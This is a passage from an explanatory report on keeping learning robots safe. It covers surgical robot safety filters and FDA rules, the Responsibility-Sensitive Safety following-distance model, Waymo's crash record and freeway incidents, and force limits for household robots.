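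How well simulated practice carries over to reality depends on the task. The review found only seven studies that compared the same task in both. A policy for pulling back soft tissue fell from 100% success in simulation to 50% on a real robot. A policy for steering a guidewire, the thin wire that leads a catheter through blood vessels, improved from 90% to 100% for one target, possibly in part because the vessel walls confine the wire. In their article on autonomous surgery, Yang and colleagues describe steering a guidewire as little more than twisting, pushing and pulling in response to X-ray images, and they expect this kind of surgery to be automated soon. Even within surgery, then, limits and training methods that suit one operation may not suit another.

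### A live animal and eight gallbladders

In 2025 the Chinese University of Hong Kong announced the first live-animal test of a system that automates several surgical tasks. A team under Dou Qi combined reinforcement learning with image-recognition models and a controller that uses camera images to guide the robot's movements. The robot practised in SurRoL, a surgical simulator, and had no further training in the physical world. In the animal it pulled back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel, despite changes in lighting and the tissue's appearance.

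This is good evidence that a robot can learn some surgical skills without exploring on anything alive, but weak evidence about how often the robot would cause harm, because CUHK gives no count of attempts or failures. The three tasks are also routine, and Dou presents the system as a "third hand" that works alongside surgeons.

SRT-H, which Kim, Chen and colleagues presented in the same year, avoided exploration by imitating surgeons. One part of the system chooses the next step and puts it into words, and another turns those words and the camera images into movements. SRT-H completed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on all eight pig specimens without human intervention. Shahid and colleagues report that a version without the two-part structure succeeded a third of the time.

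Eight successes in a row are compatible with a high rate of failure. With so few trials the 3/n rule is too rough, but the exact formula gives

1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

At 95% confidence, SRT-H could still fail in up to about 31% of cases like these. Judging how it would perform on patients would take more trials, and those would have to use living tissue, since a gallbladder on a bench doesn't bleed. The August 2026 review still lists SRT-H at the bench-testing stage.

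Surgeons also learn on patients. Yang and colleagues report that in one way of repairing a heart valve through a catheter, success has a turning point after about 50 cases, and results are still improving at 200. So medicine already accepts some risk to patients while surgeons learn. But a surgeon starts with years of relevant knowledge and doesn't make random movements to see what happens. A robot would be more comparable if it started with a sound policy, learned in small updates and had a supervisor who understood it. No one has yet shown that a surgical robot meets those conditions, and there is less reason to let a robot practise on people when it can practise a million times in a simulator.

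### SSP and its two limits

Hu and colleagues designed SSP to make a trained policy safer, whatever method produced it. SSP is a safety filter with a control barrier function for each of two limits. The spatial limit keeps the tip of the tool, x, out of a forbidden zone. For a sphere with centre c and radius r, the function is

h₁ = ‖x − c‖² − r².

The behavioural limit keeps the robot's whole state s, meaning its position and orientation, within a distance d of the nearest state in the demonstrations, s_D:

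h₂ = d² − ‖s − s_D‖².

The second limit is meant to make the first one reliable. SSP predicts the effect of each action with a neural network trained on 100 demonstrations per task, which may be badly wrong about states the demonstrations never covered.

The network also makes errors close to the demonstrations, so SSP subtracts an allowance for them. If E is the largest error that Hu and colleagues measured in the network's predicted rates of change, each action must satisfy

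predicted dh/dt − ‖∇h‖E ≥ −κh.

Suppose the forbidden sphere has a radius of 40 mm, the tip is 50 mm from its centre and κ is 1 per second. With a perfect model, the tip could approach at up to 9 mm/s. If the predicted speed can be wrong by 2 mm/s, the limit falls to 7 mm/s. At the edge of the sphere, SSP makes the tip back away at 2 mm/s in case the error is in the dangerous direction. The full method also allows for errors in the predicted state.

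Hu and colleagues tested SSP in SurRoL on four tasks: reaching a needle, picking it up, retrieving gauze and moving a block between pegs. Each task had two versions, one with a spherical forbidden zone and one with a cylindrical one, with 60 attempts at each of the eight versions. The table averages the results. A safe success is an attempt that reached the goal without entering the forbidden zone.

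| Policy | Violations without SSP | Violations with SSP | Safe successes without SSP | Safe successes with SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning guided by demonstrations | 69% | 0% | 24% | 77% |
| Imitation | 87% | 7% | 10% | 41% |

With the reinforcement-learning policy, SSP had no violations in any combination, and safe success ranged from 55% to 100%. With the imitation policy, violations reached 18% in one combination. Hu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts outside the zone will stay outside it as long as the model's errors stay within the allowance, so some assumption must have failed in the attempts with violations. A likely explanation is that the model's errors exceeded the allowance, which is based on errors already seen and can be too small for later ones.

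Robots with low violation rates weren't always useful. The imitation policy picked up the needle in 99% of attempts when nothing was in the way. With SSP and a forbidden zone, it entered the zone in no more than 5% of attempts, but picked up the needle safely in only 12%. SSP probably pushed the policy off the paths it had copied, and the policy couldn't find another.

On a physical da Vinci research robot, the reinforcement-learning policy entered the forbidden zone in all ten trials without SSP and in none with it. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but ten trials are again too few to rule out a violation rate as high as 26%. In the artificial lung, SSP steered a cutting tool around the forbidden sphere and back to its path, though a conventional path-following controller, not a learned policy, was guiding the tool.

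Hu and colleagues supplied the position and shape of every forbidden zone, and the zones didn't move. A real artery shifts when someone pulls on the tissue around it. The team plans to detect the zones from camera images, which would introduce the errors that affect any camera-based filter. SSP also doesn't limit force, so a tool could stay outside every zone and still tear what it was holding.

In principle, SSP could guard a policy that is still learning. The behavioural limit would then confine the robot to actions close to those people had demonstrated. The robot might never find a better technique, but that could be acceptable in surgery.

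### Learning on the physical robot

Few surgical robots have learned from their own physical actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained one, a da Vinci research arm protected by a recovery policy, but it practised among plastic obstacles.

The nearest thing to constrained learning on real tissue comes from Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues*. Their robot has to pull back a flap of tissue to uncover whatever lies beneath, without knowing how stretchy the flap is. It keeps a matrix J that predicts how far the visible edge of the tissue will move for a given movement of the tool. After each small pull δq, it compares the prediction with the observed movement δw and corrects the matrix:

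e = J δq − δw

J ← J − λ e δqᵀ,

where λ sets the speed of learning. Suppose the robot expects the edge to move 2 mm for each millimetre of pull, pulls by 1 mm and sees the edge move 1.2 mm. The error is 0.8 mm, so with λ at 0.5 its new expectation is 1.6 mm.

The robot starts with an estimate of J from a simulation before it touches the tissue, and it is penalized when the estimated force exceeds a safe value. Liu, Wei and colleagues tested the method on tissue outside a living body. Making small pulls and correcting after each one is a sensible way to explore. But the force estimate comes from a network trained on simulated springs, which supplied only relative forces. The robot can also still pull too hard if the pull uncovers enough to outweigh the penalty. For use in a patient, it would need to measure force directly and have a firm limit on it.

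Fazzari and colleagues used physical tests to improve the simulator instead of letting the robot explore on hardware. Reinforcement learning from scratch had often failed even in their digital twin of the gripper, so they first trained a policy on recordings from a slow but accurate planning program and then let it practise in the twin. On the physical gripper, the average force error was 3.84% over 50 runs. They then adjusted the twin's friction and cable stiffness and trained the policy further, which reduced the error to 3.24%, or about 0.4 newtons on a grip of 12.57 newtons. This approach works well for a gripper, whose parts engineers can measure, but would be much harder to apply to a patient's liver.

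Researchers commonly freeze the policy before people use it, even in low-risk studies. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) trained a simulated robot to share control of an instrument with an operator. Some versions used a learning method with an explicit safety constraint. The researchers froze every policy before two real operators tried it, although the instrument and the obstacle were simulated.

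### What regulators allow

Most surgical robots available to doctors today leave little room for a learned policy. Lee and colleagues classified the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | Number cleared | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2 | Carries out a preset task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
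| 3 | Plans for the individual patient and carries out the plan under supervision | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone |
| 4 and 5 | Works with high or full autonomy | 0 | |

The Level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. These are narrow tasks, and bone keeps its shape while the robot works. The surgeon reviews the plan before the robot acts. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and these helped with tasks such as moving the camera and taking measurements. Shahid and colleagues confirm that no system built with reinforcement learning has FDA clearance to act autonomously.

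Clearance doesn't always involve tests on patients. Lee and colleagues found clinical data for 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at Level 3. Manufacturers brought 44 of the robots to market by showing that each was substantially equivalent to an earlier device. Small changes can add up to a very different machine over successive clearances. Some observers expect the FDA to put robots at Levels 4 and 5 in its highest risk class, which requires the most demanding form of approval.

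A robot that keeps learning raises a further problem, because regulators have reviewed only a particular version of it. The FDA addresses this through predetermined change control plans, on which it issued final guidance in December 2024. Shahid and colleagues explain that the manufacturer must describe the planned modifications in advance, together with a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact. Adaptive devices can use this route, so US rules don't require their software to stay the same. But the manufacturer has to know roughly what will change, which is hard to predict for a robot that explores.

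A plan might cover a robot that adjusts its grip force between operations, keeps that force within 2 to 5 newtons, and passes a fixed set of phantom tests before each new version goes into use. Covering a policy that changes during an operation seems much harder, because nobody could test the new version before it touched the patient.

The European Union also requires an outside review of significant changes to a medical device's algorithm. According to its 2025 guidance, changes the manufacturer has planned in advance may not count as substantial under certain conditions. The EU's AI Act classes AI-enabled surgical robots as high-risk, which adds a second set of duties.

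Shahid and colleagues suggest designing robots around the American rules. A verified safety filter would be the fixed part of the device, and the policy behind it could change within limits stated in the plan. They expect this to reduce the evidence a manufacturer has to supply, though the FDA hasn't endorsed this reading. The division makes sense for many filters but is less clear-cut for one like SSP, which contains a learned model of the robot and an allowance for that model's errors. The cables that drive a da Vinci's instruments stretch with use, so a fixed model would slowly become less accurate, and updating it would change the part of the device that was supposed to stay the same.

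## Self-driving cars

People who share the road with a self-driving car have not consented to do so, and many will never ride in one. Surgical patients, by contrast, consent to an operation and can ask who or what will carry it out. The danger of a car's action also depends on what other road users do. Pulling out in front of a lorry may be harmless if the lorry driver brakes, but fatal if the driver is looking at a phone.

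Mistakes are worse at high speed, because a car at 100 km/h has 100 times the kinetic energy it has at 10 km/h. Stopping isn't a dependable fallback, because a car that halts in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle to traffic behind it. Pulling over is safer, but a car that starts at 25 metres per second and takes ten seconds to pull over needs working sensors and steering for up to 250 metres. Someone may be at the wheel to take over, but the car may also be empty.

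### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argues that absolute safety is impossible, because a car on a busy motorway with vehicles on all sides cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims instead for a car that never causes an accident and can cope with other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, including not cutting in recklessly and treating right of way as something other drivers give.

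The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. Suppose the rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, and the front car suddenly brakes. The worst case has three parts:

1. For a response time ρ, the rear car hasn't reacted and may even be accelerating, at a rate of up to a. It covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
2. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, which takes a further (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min.
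3. Meanwhile the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max and stops after v_f² / 2b_max.

The rear car needs a gap at least as large as the difference between the two stopping distances:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max,

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s². It will brake at 4 m/s² or harder, and the car ahead at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it reacts, by which time its speed is 21 m/s, and another 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. That is almost exactly the two-second gap that driving instructors teach.

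While the gap is larger than this, the rear car can drive freely. Once the gap becomes too small, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm the result for motion along the lane.

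The rule doesn't depend on how the rest of the car's software works, so engineers could use it as a safety filter around a policy that is still learning. The policy could try different speeds and gaps above 40 metres, and the filter would take over if the gap became shorter.

### Physics and convention

The formula for braking distance and the limit that tyre grip sets on braking both come from physics, and engineers can measure their own car's response time. But the braking figure of 8 m/s² for the car ahead is an assumption, and some cars can brake harder than that on a dry road. The table shows how much the result depends on such assumptions.

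| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Own braking of at least 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Car ahead could stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Wet road halves both braking rates | 70.5 m |

If the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the proof fails. A car could avoid this risk by leaving enough room to stop even if the car ahead stopped instantly, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic couldn't flow normally if everyone left so much room. They want regulators to set the assumed values, since these define what one driver may reasonably expect of another.

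Other parts of RSS are more obviously conventions. For example, when two cars meet head-on in a lane, the one going the wrong way is supposed to brake harder. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. A car that learned to merge in one city may therefore be too cautious or too aggressive in another, even if the roads are identical.

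The distance rule also assumes that the car has measured the traffic correctly. If the car ahead is doing 15 m/s but the sensors measure 20 m/s, the true safe distance is 51 metres, and a car following at 40 metres is too close. An inattentive driver can still hit a car from behind when it stops properly, and RSS then determines who is to blame but doesn't prevent the injury. The distance formula can't be used to determine whether a lane is closed for roadworks or whether a police officer's hand signal overrides a green light.

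### Where cars learn to drive

Self-driving cars do most of their trial and error in simulators. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported training a driving policy entirely through *self-play*, in which copies of the policy drive among one another, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents, and it did well in tests based on recorded human traffic despite never having trained on human data.

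Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to relying on such figures for a reason beyond the usual sim-to-real gap. Engineers may show that a simulator correctly predicts one policy's accident rate, but a new policy might, very rarely, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include that reaction, because the old policy never provoked it. This is a serious problem for reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by finding behaviour that earlier versions didn't show. More realistic simulated drivers would help, but engineers would have to keep checking the simulator as the policy changed.

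Recorded fleet data contain real human reactions, but only to what the recording car did. If a learning car brakes earlier than the recording car did, the recorded driver behind it can't respond and may pass straight through it. Engineers can replace the recorded drivers with simulated ones, but then they again have to model how people react.

Closed tracks allow tests with real braking and real tyres. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo enters new areas in steps that include closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads. The public-road stage is hard to skip. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that people take their driving test in real traffic because that is the only place an examiner can see how they deal with others.

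Much of the published research on cars that learn on physical hardware has used small cars. In *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Viitala, Boney and colleagues (2020) had a miniature car learn from scratch to follow a track in less than five minutes of driving. The only safety signal it received was that an attempt ended when it left the track. In *FastRLAP*, Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023) trained a small radio-controlled car to race in under 20 minutes, and it recovered by itself from collisions during training. SOOPER's race car in 2026 was also remote-controlled, but it had a limit on harm during learning. Small cars can learn from collisions that would be dangerous in a full-sized car, so engineers can infer little from their speed of learning about how a full-sized car should explore.

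### Learning to Drive in a Day

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known experiment with a full-sized car, in which the British company Wayve taught a two-seat electric Renault Twizy to follow a lane. The car's neural network received images from one forward-facing camera, along with the car's speed and steering angle. It started with random weights and learned on 250 metres of private road.

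The reward was the car's forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The policy therefore learned to get as far as it could before the driver intervened. After each episode, the driver took about ten seconds to steer back to the middle of the lane, while the on-board computer spent about 25 seconds updating the policy.

Kendall and colleagues first tuned the learning settings in a simulator. On the road, they compared a policy that learned directly from camera images with one that used a second network to compress each image into a short description. The table gives the best result for each, along with the results for two simple policies that didn't learn.

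| Policy | Practice | Takeovers in the 250 m test |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 |
| Learned from camera images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | 0 |

The most successful policy drove only 195.5 metres in training, which is less than the length of the road. It averaged about 18 metres per episode. This was impressive for 2018, but the result came from one short road, and a best result doesn't show how often the method would work.

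The low speed, the private road and the driver kept the car safe, because the algorithm had no safeguards of its own. The car explored by adding random noise to its steering and speed. The noise had to be mild enough for the driver to anticipate, which limited how widely the car could explore. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the team could cancel the episode and restore the earlier policy, so the car didn't learn from those encounters.

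The method becomes less suitable as the driving gets harder. Kendall and colleagues note that a better car needs fewer takeovers and so receives less information about its mistakes. A car that earns reward for avoiding takeovers might also avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. At higher speeds, the safety driver also has less time to step in.

### The safety driver in Tempe

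On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car wasn't using reinforcement learning, but the test, like any supervised trial on a public road, relied on a person to take over if the unproven software driving the car failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so she was then more than 100 metres ahead. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

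The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at that point, because false alarms could otherwise cause violent braking. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. These decisions left the emergency to the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone until about a second before the collision. The driver braked only after the car had hit Herzberg.

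A driver who reacted in one second and braked at 7 m/s² would have needed about 45 metres to stop from 70 km/h. An alert at the first detection would have left enough time to stop, but an alert 1.2 seconds before impact was too late. The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

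Uber could have avoided some of these failures without better learning methods. When it returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. As the software improves, though, human supervisors may become less reliable, because someone who has watched a car drive correctly for hours has less reason to expect a failure and finds it harder to stay alert.

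Waymo's driverless cars have no backup driver. A car can contact a remote worker for information about an unusual scene, but it can't rely on that help for emergency braking. The software therefore has to be good enough before Waymo removes the driver, and the company evaluates every candidate release before putting it into service. A policy that explored during a passenger's trip would bypass that evaluation.

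### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury figures correspond to about 180 crashes, compared with more than 1,000 expected from the human benchmark, a difference too large to be due to chance. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. The data come from crash reports required by US law. The method builds on Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

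The human benchmark involves some judgment. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to match. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. The benchmark also covers all human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones, so it is easier to beat than one based only on sober, attentive drivers.

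Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. In Austin, however, their crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, but that figure covers a different kind of crash over a longer period.

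The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a much smaller reduction. These 88 make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, another driver may have hit the Waymo from behind, which the Waymo could not have prevented by keeping a longer following distance, but the published totals don't separate crashes by fault.

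These results are strong evidence that a self-driving car whose makers have tested each release can be safer on city streets than the average driver. Waymo excludes freeways from the results because it has driven too few miles on them.

### The freeway closures

Waymo's most visible failures in 2026 happened on those excluded roads. The company suspended freeway rides in May after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. It then issued a recall because cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return of freeway rides in late July.

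On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front to make it slow down. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city that had them, but it still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

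The closures caused no collisions or injuries, so a cost function that counts only crashes would miss them, as well as forced emergency stops. A car that enters a coned-off lane may keep a safe distance from every other vehicle and still be heading for a road worker. Human drivers know that cones and a patrol car weaving across the lanes change what they may do, even if the road looks passable.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). The car had followed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.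 Waymo had finished installing the fix for this second problem on 6 November.

### How many miles would be enough

In 2016 the research institute RAND asked whether developers could establish the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving them, and concluded that they couldn't do it by that means alone. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives RAND's estimate that a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. The 3/n rule gives the same answer:

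3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. "Driving to Safety" (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20%, at the same confidence level, would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles.

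Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first figure, but they don't pass RAND's test, which allows no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in one of the others. Waymo wasn't at fault, but RAND's comparison is with all road deaths, whoever caused them. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes.

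Those miles also combine many versions of the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if "a single line of code has changed", testing must start again, because the change could have introduced a new fault. This is too strict if engineers have good evidence that a change is harmless. But an update can fail to do what its makers expect. According to Claims Journal, US regulators are investigating whether a 2025 software update succeeded in making Waymo's cars wait behind school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Most of the recorded violations date from after Waymo said the fix was in place.

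A bad update takes longer to detect when the harm it causes is rare. If a fleet drove 5 million miles a week and a new release doubled its injury crashes from Waymo's present rate, it would have about 27 such crashes in four weeks instead of 13, and engineers would probably notice. At the death rate for human drivers that RAND used, the same fleet would have an average of only 0.2 deaths in that time, so engineers could not detect even a doubling. A company can therefore monitor minor harm closely and still know little about whether its latest version is more likely to kill someone.

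One argument against waiting for better evidence comes from another RAND study, cited by Waymo, which modelled releasing self-driving cars at different times. It found that releasing them when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This supports using a policy already better than human drivers, but it gives much less support to random exploration on public roads. A car could be worse than a human driver while it learns, and it can also be improved in simulators and supervised tests.

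### Standards and rules

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and software bugs. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out in 2017, a car with no such faults can still make a dangerous decision. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a sensor that performs poorly in fog or a planner that handles roadworks incorrectly. It also covers foreseeable misuse.

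Under the standard, developers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They should redesign or restrict the car to address known hazards, and use tests and road data to find unknown ones, until they can justify the remaining risk. The standard doesn't prescribe a number of miles. For Waymo, closed freeway lanes had become a known hazard by May, so the question in November was whether its remedy had worked.

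In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. No federal agency approves the driving software in advance. Companies must report certain crashes, and the regulator can investigate and seek a recall, which may be a software update. States can also require their own permits. California requires separate permission for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering rides to the public, and it changed Waymo's permission to offer rides to keep its cars off freeways. Potter reports that Waymo must show its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the state lifts the restriction.

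The European Union requires fully automated vehicles to be approved before sale. Under a 2022 regulation, an authority examines the manufacturer's safety case and safety management system, and tests the vehicle on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must also report on safety once the cars are in use. The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle regulations like this one, but its requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to surgical robots.

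Many countries outside the United States, including EU members and Japan, also apply United Nations vehicle regulations. Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, sets a number of the kind RSS needs. At 60 km/h, it requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, to the vehicle ahead. The RSS formula gives 30 metres with the braking rates from the example. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, in which a safety case is central.

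Regulation 156, on software updates, requires a manufacturer to keep a record of the approved software in each type of vehicle and to assess every update before release. If an update affects something the authorities approved, they must consider it again. These rules suit a company that trains a policy at its own site and releases a new version every few weeks, but a car that revised its own policy after each journey would need a new assessment each time.

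## Household robots

A maker of household robots can't test them in every home where they will work, whereas a driving company can test its software on the streets its cars will use. One kitchen may have a gas hob, and another may have a toddler who opens drawers. The people nearby may be children, visitors or someone asleep upstairs, and few have any training in supervising a machine. However, a household robot usually doesn't have to act quickly, and most of its mistakes do little harm.

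### Cheap mistakes and grave ones

A household robot's mistakes can be minor, such as dropping a cup, but it could also spill soup on a child, let the dog out onto the road, put one person's tablets in another's pill box, or mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, which releases chlorine gas. It can also invade people's privacy because it carries cameras through bedrooms and bathrooms.

Even a reliable robot would make many mistakes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day. If only one mistake in 10,000 injured someone, the robot would still cause an injury every 100 days on average.

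A single limit on average harm works badly when the harms are very unequal. Suppose engineers count a broken cup as 1 unit of harm and a scald as 1,000, and allow an average of 1 unit per week. A robot could meet this limit by breaking a cup every week, or by scalding someone once in 1,000 weeks (about 19 years). If 10,000 homes had the second kind of robot, ten people would be scalded in an average week, even though each robot might seem safer to its owner than one that breaks cups. With separate limits, engineers can permit exploration where mistakes do little harm, such as in how to grip a plastic cup, and forbid it around boiling water.

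A household robot's owner can help it in ways its maker can't, because the owner knows which cupboard holds the medicines and which vase belonged to a grandmother. But when the robot asks for help, the answer might come too late or from a young child.

Training on data from more homes can help robots handle some of the differences between homes. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a vision-language-action model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The model performed better as the training data covered more homes, and with about 100 it came close to the performance of a model trained in the test home. The model learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, so the result suggests that a robot can learn much about unfamiliar kitchens without exploring in them. It is weaker evidence about rare dangers, which demonstrations seldom include.

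Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit says makers of humanoids are about a decade behind the car industry in collecting and learning from unexpected failures (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). iMerit has an interest in the claim because it sells services for this work. Still, nothing comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles exists for housework.

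### Force, pressure and speed

Engineers can write some household limits as numbers. The best-developed limits come from factories, where collaborative robots share a workspace with people. ISO, the international standards body, published limits for contact with 29 points on the body in a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated the requirements for collaborative robots, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The table gives sample values from the 2016 specification.

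| Part of the body | Force while pressing or trapping | Force in a brief impact | Pressure while pressing or trapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | None permitted | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Back of the hand | 140 N | 280 N | 190–200 N/cm² |
| Shin | 130 N | 260 N | 220 N/cm² |

These limits are far higher than the 2 to 5 newtons that surgical researchers give for grasping tissue, because skin and muscle protect what lies beneath. The pressure limit matters most for sharp objects. A knife that touches someone with 5 newtons of force over 0.005 square centimetres exerts 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, several times the table's limit for any part of the body.

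Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring:

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot.

F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and the masses are those of the parts that collide. For an adult's abdomen, the specification uses a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg. A robot whose moving part has an effective mass of 5 kg may hit the abdomen at up to about 1.04 m/s.

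The formula permits a higher speed for a child than for an adult, because a lighter body gives way more easily. If the mass falls to 10 kg and everything else stays the same, the permitted speed rises to 1.2 m/s. That would be safe only if a child's abdomen could take the same force as an adult's, but the pressure limits come from a study of 100 healthy adults, who reported when pressure began to hurt. If a child could safely take only half the force, the speed limit would be 0.6 m/s.

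Height matters too, because a four-year-old's face is at about the level of a kitchen worktop. An arm that would brush an adult's stomach could hit a child in the face, where the specification permits no impact. The robot therefore has to recognise who is in front of it before it can apply the right limit.

A robot can also stop before any contact. If it can't measure how fast a person is approaching, the industrial rules use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. If an arm moves at 0.5 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs 0.3 seconds to brake, the person covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 seconds and the arm covers about 0.13 m. The arm therefore has to begin stopping when the person is 0.77 m away, plus an allowance for sensor error. In a narrow kitchen, it would be stopped much of the time.

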